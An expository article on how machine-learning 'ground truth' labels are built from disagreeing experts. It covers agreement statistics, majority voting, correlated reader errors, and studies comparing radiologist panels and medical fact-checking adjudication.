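# Ground truth from disagreeing experts: labels as proxies for a target that cannot be computed

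## Two meanings of ground truth, and how agreement is measured

In machine learning, "ground truth" usually means the answers that developers treat as correct when they train and test a model. For a program that looks for pneumonia on chest X-rays, it is typically a file that marks each X-ray as showing pneumonia or not. In medicine and law, these answers usually come from an expert or a small group of experts. Experts who look at the same case often disagree, and some also disagree with their own earlier answers. Most datasets still hold only one answer per case, so whoever builds the dataset has to settle disagreements by some rule, and the model learns from the answers that rule produces.

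A doctor wants to know whether the patient's lungs are infected, or whether the patient will come to harm without treatment. That real-world state or goal is the target. The entry in the file is a proxy, recorded data that stands in for the target. Many disputes about ground truth are about how closely a given proxy matches its target, and whether anyone has checked.

### How labels train and test a model

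A labelled dataset pairs each case (a chest X-ray, a court file, a skin photograph) with a reference label, the single answer stored for that case. Developers set part of the dataset aside and train a model on the rest. The model receives an X-ray and outputs a number, say a 30% probability of pneumonia, which the training program compares with the stored label. If the label is "pneumonia", 30% was too low, and the program adjusts the model's internal weights slightly so that the same X-ray would get a higher number. It repeats this over many thousands of X-rays. Developers then run the model on the X-rays they set aside, and its accuracy is the share of those for which its answer matches the stored label.

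So the same labels are used to train the model and to test it. If the people who labelled the collection shared a habit, such as calling every faint shadow at the base of the lung pneumonia, that habit would appear in both the training and test labels. A model that learned it would score higher, and the score would not reveal the problem.

### A term from aerial reconnaissance

Woodhouse (2021), in *On 'ground' truth and why we should abandon the term*, traced the technical use of "ground truth" to American military reconnaissance. Documents from early 1964 in the CIA's online archive use the term, and a footnote in one of them explains it as finding out what surface conditions really are, to help the people who operate airborne sensors. By 1965 it had reached the civilian literature on remote sensing, the measurement of the Earth from aircraft and satellites. For example, if data from an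 aircraft indicate that a field holds wheat, someone goes to the field to check. Woodhouse counted about 6,000 remote sensing articles since 1965 with the term in the title, abstract or keywords, and more than 27,000 in other disciplines, mostly in computer science and engineering.

Specialists doubted the term "ground truth" early on. Roger Hoffer put it in quotation marks in the title of a 1972 NASA report because field crews made errors and some of the "ground" data came from aerial photographs. He preferred "surface observations". Where nobody can know a true value exactly, the international standard on measurement accuracy allows an "accepted reference value", which may come from another measurement method. Woodhouse argues that "ground truth" is a colloquial name for this value, though he grants that the phrase may have some validity in crop mapping.

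Ground truth is harder to establish for an X-ray than for a wheat field. A surveyor can walk to the field, but a radiologist (a doctor who specialises in reading medical images) who labels a film for a dataset often has little more than the film. In that case, the label is a second interpretation of the same image the model receives, rather than the direct check that the term "ground truth" suggests.

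### Hildebrandt's distinction

Mireille Hildebrandt, a legal scholar and philosopher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, distinguishes two alternative meanings of "ground truth" in her keynote slides, *Sustainable Software* (2023). In the first, ground truth is the dataset, a proxy for part of the real world or for a goal somebody wants to achieve. In the second, it is that part of the world or that goal itself, which she calls incomputable and which data and models can only approximate.

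In *Ground-Truthing in the European Health Data Space*, published the same year, Hildebrandt draws the practical consequence that if the dataset is a proxy, somebody made it by deciding which data to collect, which categories to use and whose judgement to record. She compares ground-truthing to what philosophers call a speech act, because declaring one column of the file to be the truth affects everything built on it. She thinks data scientists mostly know this, but the doctors who later buy the product may not.

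Suppose three radiologists read a chest X-ray. Two write "pneumonia", one writes "no pneumonia", and the dataset stores the majority label, "pneumonia". The model also answers "pneumonia", so the film counts as a hit. Over 1,000 films labeled this way, the model has 950 hits, and its developers announce that it is 95% accurate. Anyone with the dataset can confirm that figure if ground truth means the stored labels, but if it means the actual state of the patients' lungs, nobody has measured the model's accuracy yet.

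A model's agreement with the labels can differ from its accuracy about patients. Suppose the stored labels are wrong about the lungs for 100 of the 1,000 films, and the model disagrees with the labels on 50. If all 50 are wrongly labelled, the model is right about those and wrong only about the other 50 mislabelled films, so it is right about 950 patients. If all 50 are correctly labelled, the model has copied all 100 of the panel's errors and added 50 of its own, so it is right about 850. A model that scores 95% on this test may therefore be right about anywhere from 85% to 95% of patients. A model that was right about every patient would score 90%, less than the model that copies all the panel's errors.

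The gap can be even wider when the target is a goal. In Hildebrandt's legal example, the goal is to "do justice". Developers turn this goal into a requirement that like cases be treated alike, and turn the requirement into a specification, such as training a model on relevant case law. They can then verify that the code meets the specification. Hildebrandt considers accuracy and related metrics internal tests of this sort, because they depend on assumptions already built into the training data. She asks for external validation against the goal, and warns that fresh real-world data are not quite enough, because they are also a proxy.

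### What "incomputable" means here

In computer science, a yes-or-no problem is incomputable if no single algorithm can always return the correct answer. Hildebrandt (2019) explicitly uses the word in a different sense. In *Privacy as Protection of the Incomputable Self*, she starts with the prior question of whether events in the world can go into a computer at all. She answers that they can once somebody has translated them into data, but that something is lost, as in any translation. "Only data are computable," she writes. The pixel values of a chest film and the word "pneumonia" in the file are data, but the lung itself is not.

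A label can be good even if its target is incomputable in this sense. The air temperature outside a window is incomputable too, and thermometers measure it well. But no amount of work on a dataset will turn its labels into the target. Comparing the two requires information from outside the dataset, and how well they match varies from label to label and has to be tested.

Hildebrandt also makes a stronger claim, that a person's identity forms in the exchange between how others address that person and how the person responds, so any record of it is one of several possible renderings. Hildebrandt (2022), in *The Issue of Proxies and Choice Architectures*, gives a more everyday example. To count how many people like long hair, a researcher must first decide which behaviour counts as liking. A click on a thumbs-up icon can serve, but it is "a very remote proxy". Some concepts are what the philosopher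 W. B. Gallie called essentially contested, meaning that people disagree fundamentally about what they refer to. A dataset that picks one meaning does not end the disagreement. Justice is a good candidate, because two judges may agree on every fact and still disagree about what a right requires. Pneumonia has blurred boundaries too, but it is a poor candidate because two radiologists who disagree are mostly disagreeing about what is in the chest.

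### Readings, reductions and reference labels

Hildebrandt credits much of her thinking on this to a 2020 paper by Federico Cabitza, Andrea Campagner and Luca Maria Sconfienza, which she reviewed before publication. They distinguish concepts that many papers conflate. A reading is one expert's judgement of one case. They call the complete set of readings, from every expert on every case, the Diamond Standard. The reference labels, one per case, are the Gold Standard, a term that doctors and computer scientists use widely. A reduction is the rule that turns the set of readings into the reference labels. If only one expert read the films, the readings are the labels, and the dataset can't show where other experts would have disagreed.

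Majority vote is a common way to combine readings into a label. Other methods give more weight to readers who were confident or who have a good record, or keep the proportions, so that a film might be labelled "60% pneumonia". In adjudication, the readers discuss the case until they agree, or a further expert decides. This adds a judgement that the original readings did not contain, so repeating it with different people may produce a different label from the same readings.

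Combining several experts' answers into one label discards information about how much they disagreed. Suppose five radiologists all see pneumonia on one film, but only three of them see it on another. A majority vote labels both films "pneumonia". If the individual readings aren't kept, later users can't tell the clear film from the doubtful one, and a model is trained toward the same answer on both. Whether the majority is right more often than a single reader depends on how often the readers err and whether they err on the same films.

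A reduction has to deal with two kinds of disagreement. Inter-rater disagreement is when different experts read the same case differently. Intra-rater disagreement is when one expert reads the same case differently at different times, which researchers can detect by including an old case among new ones without telling the expert. A dataset with one reading per expert per case can show inter-rater disagreement but not intra-rater disagreement. Hildebrandt lists the "solutions" to both among the design decisions that define a ground truth, and gives radiologists and judges as examples of experts.

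### Measuring agreement

The obvious measure is the share of cases on which two readers agree. But readers agree on many cases by chance, especially when one answer is much more common than the other. Two readers who each randomly call 95% of films normal will agree on about 90% of them.

Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this. Write $p_o$ for the observed agreement and $p_e$ for the agreement that chance would give, if each reader kept to their own overall rate of positive calls but scattered those calls at random. Then

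$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

The numerator is the agreement beyond chance, and the denominator is the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. Perfect agreement gives 1, chance-level agreement gives 0, and agreement below chance gives a negative value.

Suppose two radiologists read 100 films. Both call the same 10 positive, and each calls another 10 positive that the other calls negative. Both call the remaining 70 negative. They agree on 10 + 70 = 80 films, so $p_o = 0.80$. Each reader called 20% of the films positive, so by chance both would say "positive" on 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 of the films and "negative" on 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, which gives $p_e = 0.68$. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.12 / 0.32 = 0.375, so 80% agreement is little more than a third of the way from chance agreement to perfect agreement. Papers often describe kappa values in words, and 0.375 would usually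 count as "fair", but the cut-offs between these categories rest only on the opinion of the people who proposed them.

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. For the 100 films it is 0.378, practically the same as kappa. Cohen's kappa requires two readers who have both read every film, while alpha works with any number of readers, allows missing readings, and can count confusing "mild" with "severe" as worse than confusing "mild" with "moderate". Alpha also estimates chance from all the readings pooled together, while kappa uses how often each reader gives each label. Social scientists commonly want an alpha of at least 0.8 and draw only tentative conclusions from values between 0.667 and 0.8.

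Rare findings play tricks with these measures. The table compares the films above with two other invented sets of 100.

| Finding | Both readers positive | Only one reader positive | Neither positive | Raw agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 40 | 20 (10 each) | 40 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Less common | 10 | 20 (10 each) | 70 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.375 |
| Rare | 1 | 4 (2 each) | 95 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.31 |

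In each of the top two rows, the readers disagree on 20 films, yet kappa falls from 0.60 to 0.375 because the finding is less common in the second. In the bottom row, they agree on 96 of 100 films but have the lowest kappa. Critics consider this a defect because the chance correction assumes that readers assign a fixed number of positives at random, which no radiologist does. The criticism has some merit, but the low kappa also reflects a real problem. Of the five films in the bottom row that either reader called positive, they agreed on only one. The raw percentage hides this because it includes the 95 easy negatives. Kappas from datasets with very different rates of disease are not comparable, and the underlying counts are more informative than either kappa or percent agreement.

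### Agreement and accuracy

High agreement does not show that the readers are right, since two radiologists who trained in the same department may both miss the same faint sign. Disagreement does show a minimum number of errors, because when two readers differ on a yes-or-no question with one right answer, one of them is wrong. In the worked example they differ on 20 of the 100 films, so they made at least 20 errors between them, an average error rate of at least 10%. They could also both be wrong on any number of the 80 films where they agree.

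Errors in reference labels can make a classifier look worse or better than it is, as work in remote sensing shows. Foody (2024), in *Ground Truth in Classification Accuracy Assessment*, reviewed how often experts agree when they label satellite and aerial images. In one study of a fragmented Amazonian landscape, they agreed on 92.1% of primary forest but only 48.8% of second-growth forest. Foody then simulated scoring a classifier against imperfect labels when its true accuracy was 85% in each of two classes. The classifier mostly looked worse than it was when the label errors were independent of its own, and looked better when the errors fell on the same cases. Foody expects shared errors where the labelling process resembles the classifier's own, for instance where both work from images, as a radiologist and a model do when they read the same film.

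Errors in reference labels distort measured accuracy more when a class is rare. Foody considered a class that covered 1% of cases and a reference dataset that was 86% accurate. According to the reference labels, the class covered 14.7% of cases, because 14% of the other 99% were mislabelled and these false positives far outnumbered the true ones. When the classifier's errors were independent of the reference errors, its apparent success at finding the rare class fell from its true 85% to as low as 15%, because nearly all the cases it seemed to miss did not belong to the class. Similarly, in a screening dataset for an uncommon disease, most of the people labelled ill may not have the disease, even if most of the labels are correct.

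### Is every ground truth constructed?

Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026) take the argument furthest in *Position: Every Ground Truth is a Human Construction, not an Objective Truth*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. They hold that people and their instruments construct ground truths rather than find them, that any task has several possible ground truths, and that the choice among them affects the results. For example, one team trained a model to sort the surface of Mars into 14 terrain types and got 74% accuracy. When the team merged the types into 5 coarser ones, it got 92% on the same pixels. Which set of labels is right depends on its purpose; a mission planner choosing a landing site for a rover may or may not need the distinctions that the merger erased. Similarly, a widely used dataset labels mushrooms as edible or poisonous based on a field guide.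 Its makers put mushrooms of unknown edibility in the poisonous class and kept no record of which ones they were.

They want "situated reliability", meaning reliability in a stated context, instead of general claims. It is a requirement rather than a number. Dataset makers must say where, when and for what purpose their labels hold, and researchers must build more than one ground truth for the same task and measure how much the model's score changes.

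Högberg and her co-authors consider four objections. The first is that datasets are simply the best available representations of natural facts. They reply that other choices would have led to a different ground truth, which is true but does not meet the objection, since one of several possible datasets can still be the best available. The second is that an expert can act as an oracle who is always right, or as a sensor that neutrally records what is there. Their reply here is strong, because medical experts contradict one another, and themselves a month later, while oracles and good sensors do not. The third is that more data, or more kinds of data, would solve the problem. They answer that performance may improve but the choices remain. The fourth is that all this documentation is too much work, and they answer that reliable ground truths require it. They concede that extra ground truths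 cost money but do not estimate how much, which is a serious gap for labels that need hours of a neurologist's time.

Even if ground truth is constructed, one label can be more correct than another once the question is fixed. Högberg and colleagues do not deny this, and their examples support it. In a catalogue of new craters on Mars, a crater counted as fresh only if an earlier image showed the same spot without it. They observe that some "genuinely fresh" impacts were probably labelled "not fresh" as a result, which is possible only if a crater can be fresh whatever the catalogue contains. In the mushroom example, people chose to have two classes and chose where to put the unknowns, but they did not choose which mushrooms are poisonous, so someone who relies on a wrong label could be poisoned.

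Choices of category are harder to call correct or incorrect, but they can still be better or worse for a purpose, and people can argue about them. Hildebrandt calls a ground truth "objective" if its makers have argued for it across disciplines and others can contest it, and "objectivist" if its assumptions are hidden and it is hard to challenge. Both kinds are constructed, but she clearly prefers the first. Her test is about procedure, and a well-argued, contestable label can still be false about the patient, so passing the test does not replace checking the label against the target where that is possible.

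For some labels, the judgment partly creates the fact it records. Hildebrandt, in *Law as Information in the Era of Data Driven Agency*, quotes a joke from the anthropologist Marshall Sahlins about three baseball umpires. One calls balls and strikes as they are, another as he sees them, and the veteran says "they ain't nothin' till I calls 'em". The veteran's view is wrong for pneumonia, because the infection was there before anyone read the film, but it partly fits court rulings. A court's finding of a violation takes legal effect because the court made it, so a dataset that stores "violation" has recorded a fact. People still argue in detail that a court got a case wrong, so the label can accurately record what the judges decided and remain a proxy for whether the decision was just.

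## Chest X-rays read by two panels of radiologists

Teams that collect several readings of each chest X-ray usually store the majority's answer. The argument for this comes from a theorem about juries voting on a yes-or-no question, which the French mathematician Condorcet proved in 1785. He assumed that all jurors are equally reliable, that each is right more than half the time, and that their errors are independent, so one juror's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. Under these assumptions, the majority's accuracy rises towards 100% as the jury grows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) compares the votes to tosses of a coin biased towards the truth.

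If three radiologists are each right on 80% of films and their errors are independent, all three are right on 0.8³ = 51.2% of films and exactly two are right on 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 38.4%. The majority is therefore right on 89.6% of films.

The whole gain comes from the films on which they split. Where all three agree, the vote returns the answer that any one of them would have given. They split 2–1 on 48% of films, and there a reader picked at random is right 60% of the time while the majority is right 80% of the time. That is still no better than one radiologist's average. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem* gives the general rule, in a paper on panels of AI advisers: if each reader is right with probability $p$, a majority that wins by $d$ votes is right with probability

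$$\frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^d}$$

If each reader is correct with probability $p = 0.8$, the formula in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) implies that a one-vote majority has an 80% chance of being correct, whether the vote was 2–1 or 7–6, and a unanimous panel of three has a 98.5% chance.

These figures combine votes for a finding with votes against it, which differ greatly in reliability when the finding is rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 films show a fracture, and each reader is right 80% of the time on films with and without one. A 2–1 vote for "fracture" would occur on about 19 of the 50 films with a fracture and about 91 of the 950 without, so only about 17% of those labels would be correct. Real radiologists may raise far fewer false alarms, but a narrow vote for a rare finding is still less reliable than the average suggests.

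### Errors that readers share

Real readers' errors are not independent, even when the readers work separately. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that people who never speak to each other can still make the same mistakes because they saw the same evidence, learned the same concepts or worked in the same noise and heat. Many radiologists on a panel had similar training, and they all look at the same film, so none of them can see a nodule hidden by the heart.

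Suppose every reader misreads the same tenth of the films, and their errors on the other films are independent. Each reader is still right on 80% of all films, and so on 88.9% of the other films (80 of every 90). A majority of three readers is then right on 96.6% of those films, or 86.9% of all films.

| Readers | Majority accuracy with independent errors | Majority accuracy if all err together on 10% of films |
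|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 86.9% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 89.0% |
| 7 | 96.7% | 89.6% |
| 13 | 99.3% | just under 90% |

The right-hand column never exceeds 90%, however many radiologists read the film. Dietrich and List (2004) proved more generally, in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, that when every juror judges from the same evidence, the majority's accuracy approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading. Extra radiologists extract more of the information in the film, but they can't supply information it lacks.

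Chest X-rays can miss abnormalities. Among the 50 patients with acute leukemia in *The Utility of Computed Tomography of the Chest*, 17 had a normal chest X-ray. CT scans, which show the chest in cross-section, found abnormalities in 14 of those 17, although the findings had no clinical significance in four of the 14. These patients were very ill, so the share of normal X-rays with abnormal CT scans would presumably be lower in a general population. According to *Diagnostic Performance of Different AI Tools for Chest Radiography*, some abnormalities that CT confirms may not be detectable on an X-ray, because it flattens the whole chest into one image with little contrast between soft tissues.

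A whole panel can also miss a finding that another reader sees. In *Interpretation of Thoracic Radiography Shows Large Discrepancies*, which used films from an emergency unit, the radiology residents all missed the same 20–30% or so of the cases of pneumonia, pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall) and pleural effusion (fluid in the same space) that at least one board-certified radiologist had marked. A majority vote among the residents would have labelled these films negative.

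In general, the majority's accuracy can't be worked out from how often pairs of readers agree. Groups with the same correlation between every pair of members can have majorities of very different accuracy, according to *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026). The same review covers a 1992 result by Ladha that a majority can gain accuracy when errors in different groups tend not to coincide, which is a reason to recruit readers with different training.

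### Thirteen radiologists and 417 knee scans

In *The Elephant in the Machine*, Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues (2020) applied the voting argument to medical labels. They assumed that doctors are right in 80–90% of cases and estimated that a panel of three is about eight percentage points more accurate than its average member. Seven readers can make a yes-or-no label highly accurate, but never 100% accurate. These results assume that the readers' errors are uncorrelated, which they thought was seldom true.

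Their own data support this. They asked 13 specialist radiologists in Italy to mark 417 knee MRI scans as normal or abnormal, and compared the answers with the labels in MRNet, the public dataset the scans came from. The radiologists were right 81% of the time on average. If their errors had been independent, the majority vote would have been wrong on about 2 scans. It was wrong on 61, so combining the 13 readings raised accuracy only from 81% to about 85%.

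Large majorities were wrong more often than the formula predicts. On 25 of the 61 scans, at least 10 of the 13 radiologists chose the wrong answer. With independent readers of this quality, a 10–3 majority would be wrong about once in 25,000 votes, but majorities of that size or larger were wrong on 25 of 322 scans. The radiologists' confidence was also little help in identifying errors, since 57% of the wrong readings were made with high confidence.

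But "wrong" in this study means different from MRNet's label, which is also a reading. The dataset's makers extracted the labels by hand from clinical reports, according to *A Torn ACL Mapping in Knee MRI Images*. *Deep-learning-assisted diagnosis for knee magnetic resonance imaging* reports that they used the majority vote of three radiologists for a separate set of 120 exams. So on each of the 61 scans, an earlier reading conflicts with the majority of 13 later ones. In some of the lopsided cases the earlier reading may be mistaken, although whoever wrote the report may have known things about the patient that the scan does not show. Surgical findings could settle which reading was right. The study shows that these radiologists' readings were far from independent, but it cannot show exactly how often their majority was wrong about the knees.

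Cabitza and colleagues also worked out how imperfect labels affect a model's reported score. If a model matches 98% of labels that are themselves 85% accurate, they multiply the two figures and put its actual accuracy at 83%. With yes-or-no labels, its actual accuracy could be anywhere from 83% to 87%.

### A second panel for every film

When no outside label exists, a dataset's makers can still convene a second panel and check whether it assigns the same labels. Duggan, Reicher and colleagues (2021) did this for chest X-rays in *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography*. Four of the five researchers worked at Google Health.

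They collected 1,100 frontal films, one per patient, from five hospitals in India. Most films in ordinary practice show none of the six findings they were studying, so they used the clinical reports to pick 500 films that were probably abnormal and 600 that were probably normal. They later dropped 17 for poor image quality or technical faults. The six findings were airspace opacity (a white patch where the lung should hold air, as in pneumonia), cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart), pulmonary edema (fluid in the lungs), fractures, nodules (small round spots that may be cancer) and pneumothorax.

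Nine radiologists, all certified by the American Board of Radiology, worked in two groups, one of four and one of five. For each film, Duggan and colleagues drew three readers at random from each group, so every film had two panels with no member in common. The readers first worked alone and marked each finding as present or absent. For nodules and pneumothorax they could also hedge, and Duggan and colleagues counted a hedge as "present".

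The team then compared three ways of turning three readings into a label. Under majority vote, a finding is present if at least two readers marked it. Under maximum sensitivity, one positive reading is enough. The third method was adjudication by written discussion. When a panel disagreed, its members took turns, in random order, to reopen the film on a website, read each other's labels and comments, and label it again. They did not know each other's identities. Each panel had up to two rounds, and a majority vote settled any remaining disagreement. The first group continued for up to three more rounds so the team could see whether longer discussion helped.

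The table gives Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure of agreement. The first column compares one reader from each group, and the other columns compare the two panels' labels.

| Finding | Single readers | Majority vote | Maximum sensitivity | Adjudication | Main source of disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airspace opacity | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.61 | Classification |
| Cardiomegaly | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.68 | Threshold |
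| Edema | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.44 | Threshold |
| Fracture | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.74 | Detection |
| Nodule | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.33 | All three |
| Pneumothorax | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.51 | Mostly detection |

On every finding, the two panels' majority votes agreed better than two single readers did, but they still did not agree well. No finding reached an alpha of 0.8 under any method, and only fractures and cardiomegaly, the latter with adjudicated labels, passed 0.667, the minimum social scientists accept for tentative conclusions. Raw agreement was above 70% even where alpha was about 0.3, because most films were negative for any given finding.

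### Detection, threshold and classification

No method was best for every finding, which Duggan and colleagues attribute to the different kinds of disagreement between readers. A detection disagreement arises when one reader notices something that another overlooks, such as a hairline crack in a rib. In a threshold disagreement, both readers see the same faint marking but differ on whether it is real or serious enough to count. In a classification disagreement, both see a definite abnormality but give it different names.

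Readers disagreed about fractures because some of them missed subtle ones. Once someone pointed out a fracture, the others generally accepted it, and in the first group every disputed fracture was finally labeled "present". For errors like these, requiring two votes discards correct findings. Suppose each reader independently spots 60% of fractures and never invents one. A majority of three then catches 65%, while maximum sensitivity catches 94%. Of the fractures marked by at least one of two panels, both panels would mark 48% under majority vote and 88% under maximum sensitivity. Under these assumptions, maximum sensitivity makes the labels both more complete and more reproducible. Adjudication did almost as well in the study, scoring 0.74 against 0.75 for maximum sensitivity, but it took extra rounds of reading.

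The maximum-sensitivity rule, which labels a film abnormal if any reader marks it, depends on readers rarely raising false alarms. If each of three readers independently marks 5% of healthy films by mistake, the rule mislabels 14% of healthy films, while a majority vote mislabels 0.7%.

Readers in the pilot could not agree on where "no edema" ended and "mild edema" began, so Duggan and colleagues asked only about edema that was at least moderate. Alpha between the two panels' majority votes was still only 0.30. Maximum sensitivity lowered it slightly, because the label then follows whichever of the three readers has the lowest threshold for calling edema, and that threshold depends on who is on the panel. Discussion raised alpha to 0.44, and most disputes ended in "absent". Discussion can work especially well when readers have something to measure. On one film, two of three readers had called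 the heart normal until the third measured its width against that of the chest and convinced them.

Disagreements over airspace opacity can come from how readers classify a white patch, which may be infection, fluid or, in very ill patients, both. The first group's panels initially disagreed over opacity and edema on 51 films. After discussion, 20 of these had opacity only, 11 had edema only, 15 had both and 5 had neither. Maximum sensitivity removed the panel's whole advantage for airspace opacity, leaving alpha at 0.43, about the same as for two single readers. This happened because one reader's choice of name was enough to decide the label.

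Nodules combined all three problems. A small spot is easy to miss, may be too faint to count, and may be something else, such as a blood vessel seen end-on. Discussion even lowered agreement, from 0.37 to 0.33. Part of that drop comes from the scoring, because the second group tended to hedge on possible nodules that the first group called absent, and hedges counted as "present".

Duggan and colleagues therefore recommend a rule for each kind of finding. They favour maximum sensitivity for fractures and, to a lesser extent, pneumothorax. For edema and heart size, they want agreed definitions, followed by discussion. A majority may be enough to classify opacities and nodules, though they add that another type of scan may be necessary. The advice is sensible, but they chose each rule using the same films on which they measured its performance, so the rules need testing on new films with new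 readers.

### Agreement between panels is not accuracy

Discussion settled 88% of disagreements within two rounds, but a panel could agree on a wrong label. On one film, some readers in each group noticed a possible pneumothorax at the top of the left lung. After discussion, one panel labelled it "present" and the other "absent". At least one of those labels was wrong, and nobody could have detected this from one panel's labels alone. The groups' habits also differed. Even after adjudication, for each finding except fractures, the second group marked between 25 and 66 films that the first did not. A model trained on the second group's labels would have learned to report more disease than one trained on the first's.

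Agreement between two panels shows only that the label is reproducible, and Duggan and colleagues had no CT scans to check it against. *Node-RADS in cervical cancer* compared two groups' readings with pathology. A senior and a junior group each reached a consensus on whether cancer had spread to the lymph nodes of 439 patients, and the two consensus readings agreed well, with a kappa of 0.78. Pathologists who examined the tissue found cancer in the nodes of about 110 patients. The senior group had missed about 26 of these patients and the junior group about 50.

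CT can serve as the reference for chest X-rays, as pathology does for other images, but someone still has to decide what the label should mean. *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system* used CT to determine whether each abnormality was present, then separated the confirmed abnormalities that a reader could reasonably identify on the X-ray from those a reader could not. Labeling whether the patient has a nodule is useful for finding out what X-ray screening misses. For a model that is given only the X-ray, it is fairer to label whether the nodule is visible there, but this again requires radiologists to agree on what counts as visible.

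*Evaluation of artificial intelligence on a reference standard based on subjective interpretation* (2021), a comment in *The Lancet Digital Health*, accepts a proxy as a reference standard if the proxy correlates highly with the clinical outcome. When researchers have no reference standard, the comment recommends that they drop words like "accuracy" and "sensitivity" and report agreement with a comparison method. Some recent teams are careful not to overclaim. For *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026), a radiologist and two residents relabelled 50 study images without seeing the original labels. The team named the new labels the "Platinum Standard" but described them as "a competing expert reference, not a demonstrated improvement", and ran its main analyses against both sets.

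Scoring a model against alternative labels takes little work once the readings exist, and it can reveal instability that an average doesn't show. *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification of Breast-Cancer Pathology AI Agreement* (2026) compared one fixed model with pathologists' annotations made under two conditions. The model's average agreement hardly changed, yet about one in five paired annotations switched between agreeing and disagreeing with it.

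### Who sways a panel

Discussion can also lead a panel to the wrong answer, because a senior or forceful radiologist may sway the others. Duggan and colleagues call this the "dominant voice in the room" phenomenon. Anonymous written comments hide each reader's rank and manner, and the random order means that no one always goes first. However, anonymity also prevents readers from giving extra weight to a colleague who specialises in chest films.

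Anonymity does not stop a wrong comment from persuading other readers. Once readers have seen each other's arguments, three matching labels are no longer independent evidence, so the 98.5% figure for a unanimous independent panel does not apply. Persuasion is also hard to distinguish from the benefit of a second look. Readers in the study reopened the film in each round, so some may have changed their answers because they looked again rather than because of the comments.

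One alternative is to send films to separate arbitrators. *Standardized Interpretation of Chest Radiographs in Cases of Pediatric Pneumonia* used a primary panel and an arbitration panel for a large study of sick children. Kappa for consolidation, the dense opacity typical of pneumonia, was 0.50 in the primary panel and 0.61 in the arbitration panel, so even the arbitrators disagreed quite often. Another option is to forbid discussion. For *Ran Score* (2026), six radiologists independently labelled the findings described in written X-ray reports. A label needed four of the six votes, and there was no adjudicator.

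For the *RSNA Large Language Model Benchmark Dataset for Chest Radiographs of Cardiothoracic Disease* (2026), three radiologists reviewed each film without seeing one another's assessments. But all three were asked to agree or disagree with the same labels, which a language model had extracted from the original report. A plausible but wrong label could therefore lead all three to the same error.

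### Medical experts and fact-checkers

An adjudicator can look up the answer for a written medical claim, but not for a chest X-ray. *Beyond Majority Vote* (Cecil and Freedman, September 2026) compared adjudication by medical experts with adjudication by fact-checkers who consulted published sources, using 541 chatbot answers to questions about cystic fibrosis and children's infections. The chatbot had been instructed to include an error in 140 of them.

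Cecil and Freedman divided the answers into short sections. First-pass annotators (medical professionals, students in medical training and AI researchers) marked the sections they thought contained factual errors. Their agreement was poor, with an alpha of 0.15. They unanimously found an error in only six of the 1,741 sections that had a factual claim and at least two annotators. Cecil and Freedman then had OpenAI's GPT-5 look for errors, and sent 834 sections to adjudication. The annotators had disagreed on 402 of these, and GPT-5 alone had flagged another 389. Most of the rest were sections where the prompt had asked for an error and nobody had found one.

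Both kinds of adjudicator judged all 834 sections. Most sections had one adjudicator of each kind, and some had two. The 21 medical experts, all general practitioners, relied on what they already knew. The 156 fact-checkers had to find a trustworthy source and copy out the passage that best supported their judgement. Both groups also read the comments of whoever had flagged an error.

| | Medical experts | Fact-checkers |
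|---|---|---|
| Sections with an error | 692 | 596 |
| Sections without an error | 120 | 172 |
| Sections on which two adjudicators split | 22 | 66 |
| Agreement where two of the same kind judged a section | 81% | 67% |
| Alpha for those sections | 0.05 | 0.15 |

The alphas are low partly because errors were common in this pool, which makes chance agreement high, but the counts are still discouraging. Two experts judged 114 of the sections. At least one of them found no error in 24 of these, but they agreed on only two of those 24. Experts and fact-checkers gave the same verdict 73% of the time. Only the expert saw an error in 17.9% of sections, about twice the 9.1% where only the fact-checker did.

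GPT-5's score depended heavily on the choice of labels. Cecil and Freedman first tested it on the sections where all the first-pass annotators agreed. Its precision, the share of its flags that matched labelled errors, was 2%, which would make it useless. When they added the adjudicated sections, precision rose to 90%, whether the adjudicators were experts or fact-checkers. Its recall, the share of labelled errors that it flagged, was 71% with the experts' labels and 80% with the fact-checkers' labels. An individual first-pass annotator found only about a fifth of the errors in either set of labels.

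These scores are biased in GPT-5's favor, because its flags helped decide which sections the adjudicators saw. Fresh runs, whose new flags nobody had adjudicated, had a precision of 81–82% and a recall of 67% or 74%. That recall is lower but still far above the annotators', so the finding that single annotators miss many errors seems solid, though the exact error rate is much less certain.

The comments strongly influenced the experts, who found an error in 65% of their judgements before reading them and in another 20% afterwards. Some changes were clearly improvements. One expert had accepted a statement that ulcerative colitis causes greasy stools, then read the comment and explained why it usually does not. But only experts who had not yet reported an error got the follow-up question, which came with an instruction to assume that the comments were correct. This design makes "error" answers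 more likely, so some of the gap between experts and fact-checkers may come from the questionnaire rather than from medical knowledge.

Matching labels could also hide a disagreement. One chatbot answer stated that people with cystic fibrosis typically need 200–300% of standard calories. The fact-checker marked an error after finding a children's hospital document that listed the needs of many teenagers with the disease as 30–50% more than their peers. The expert also marked an error, but because of other claims in the same section, and thought that many children with the disease need two to three times the usual calories.

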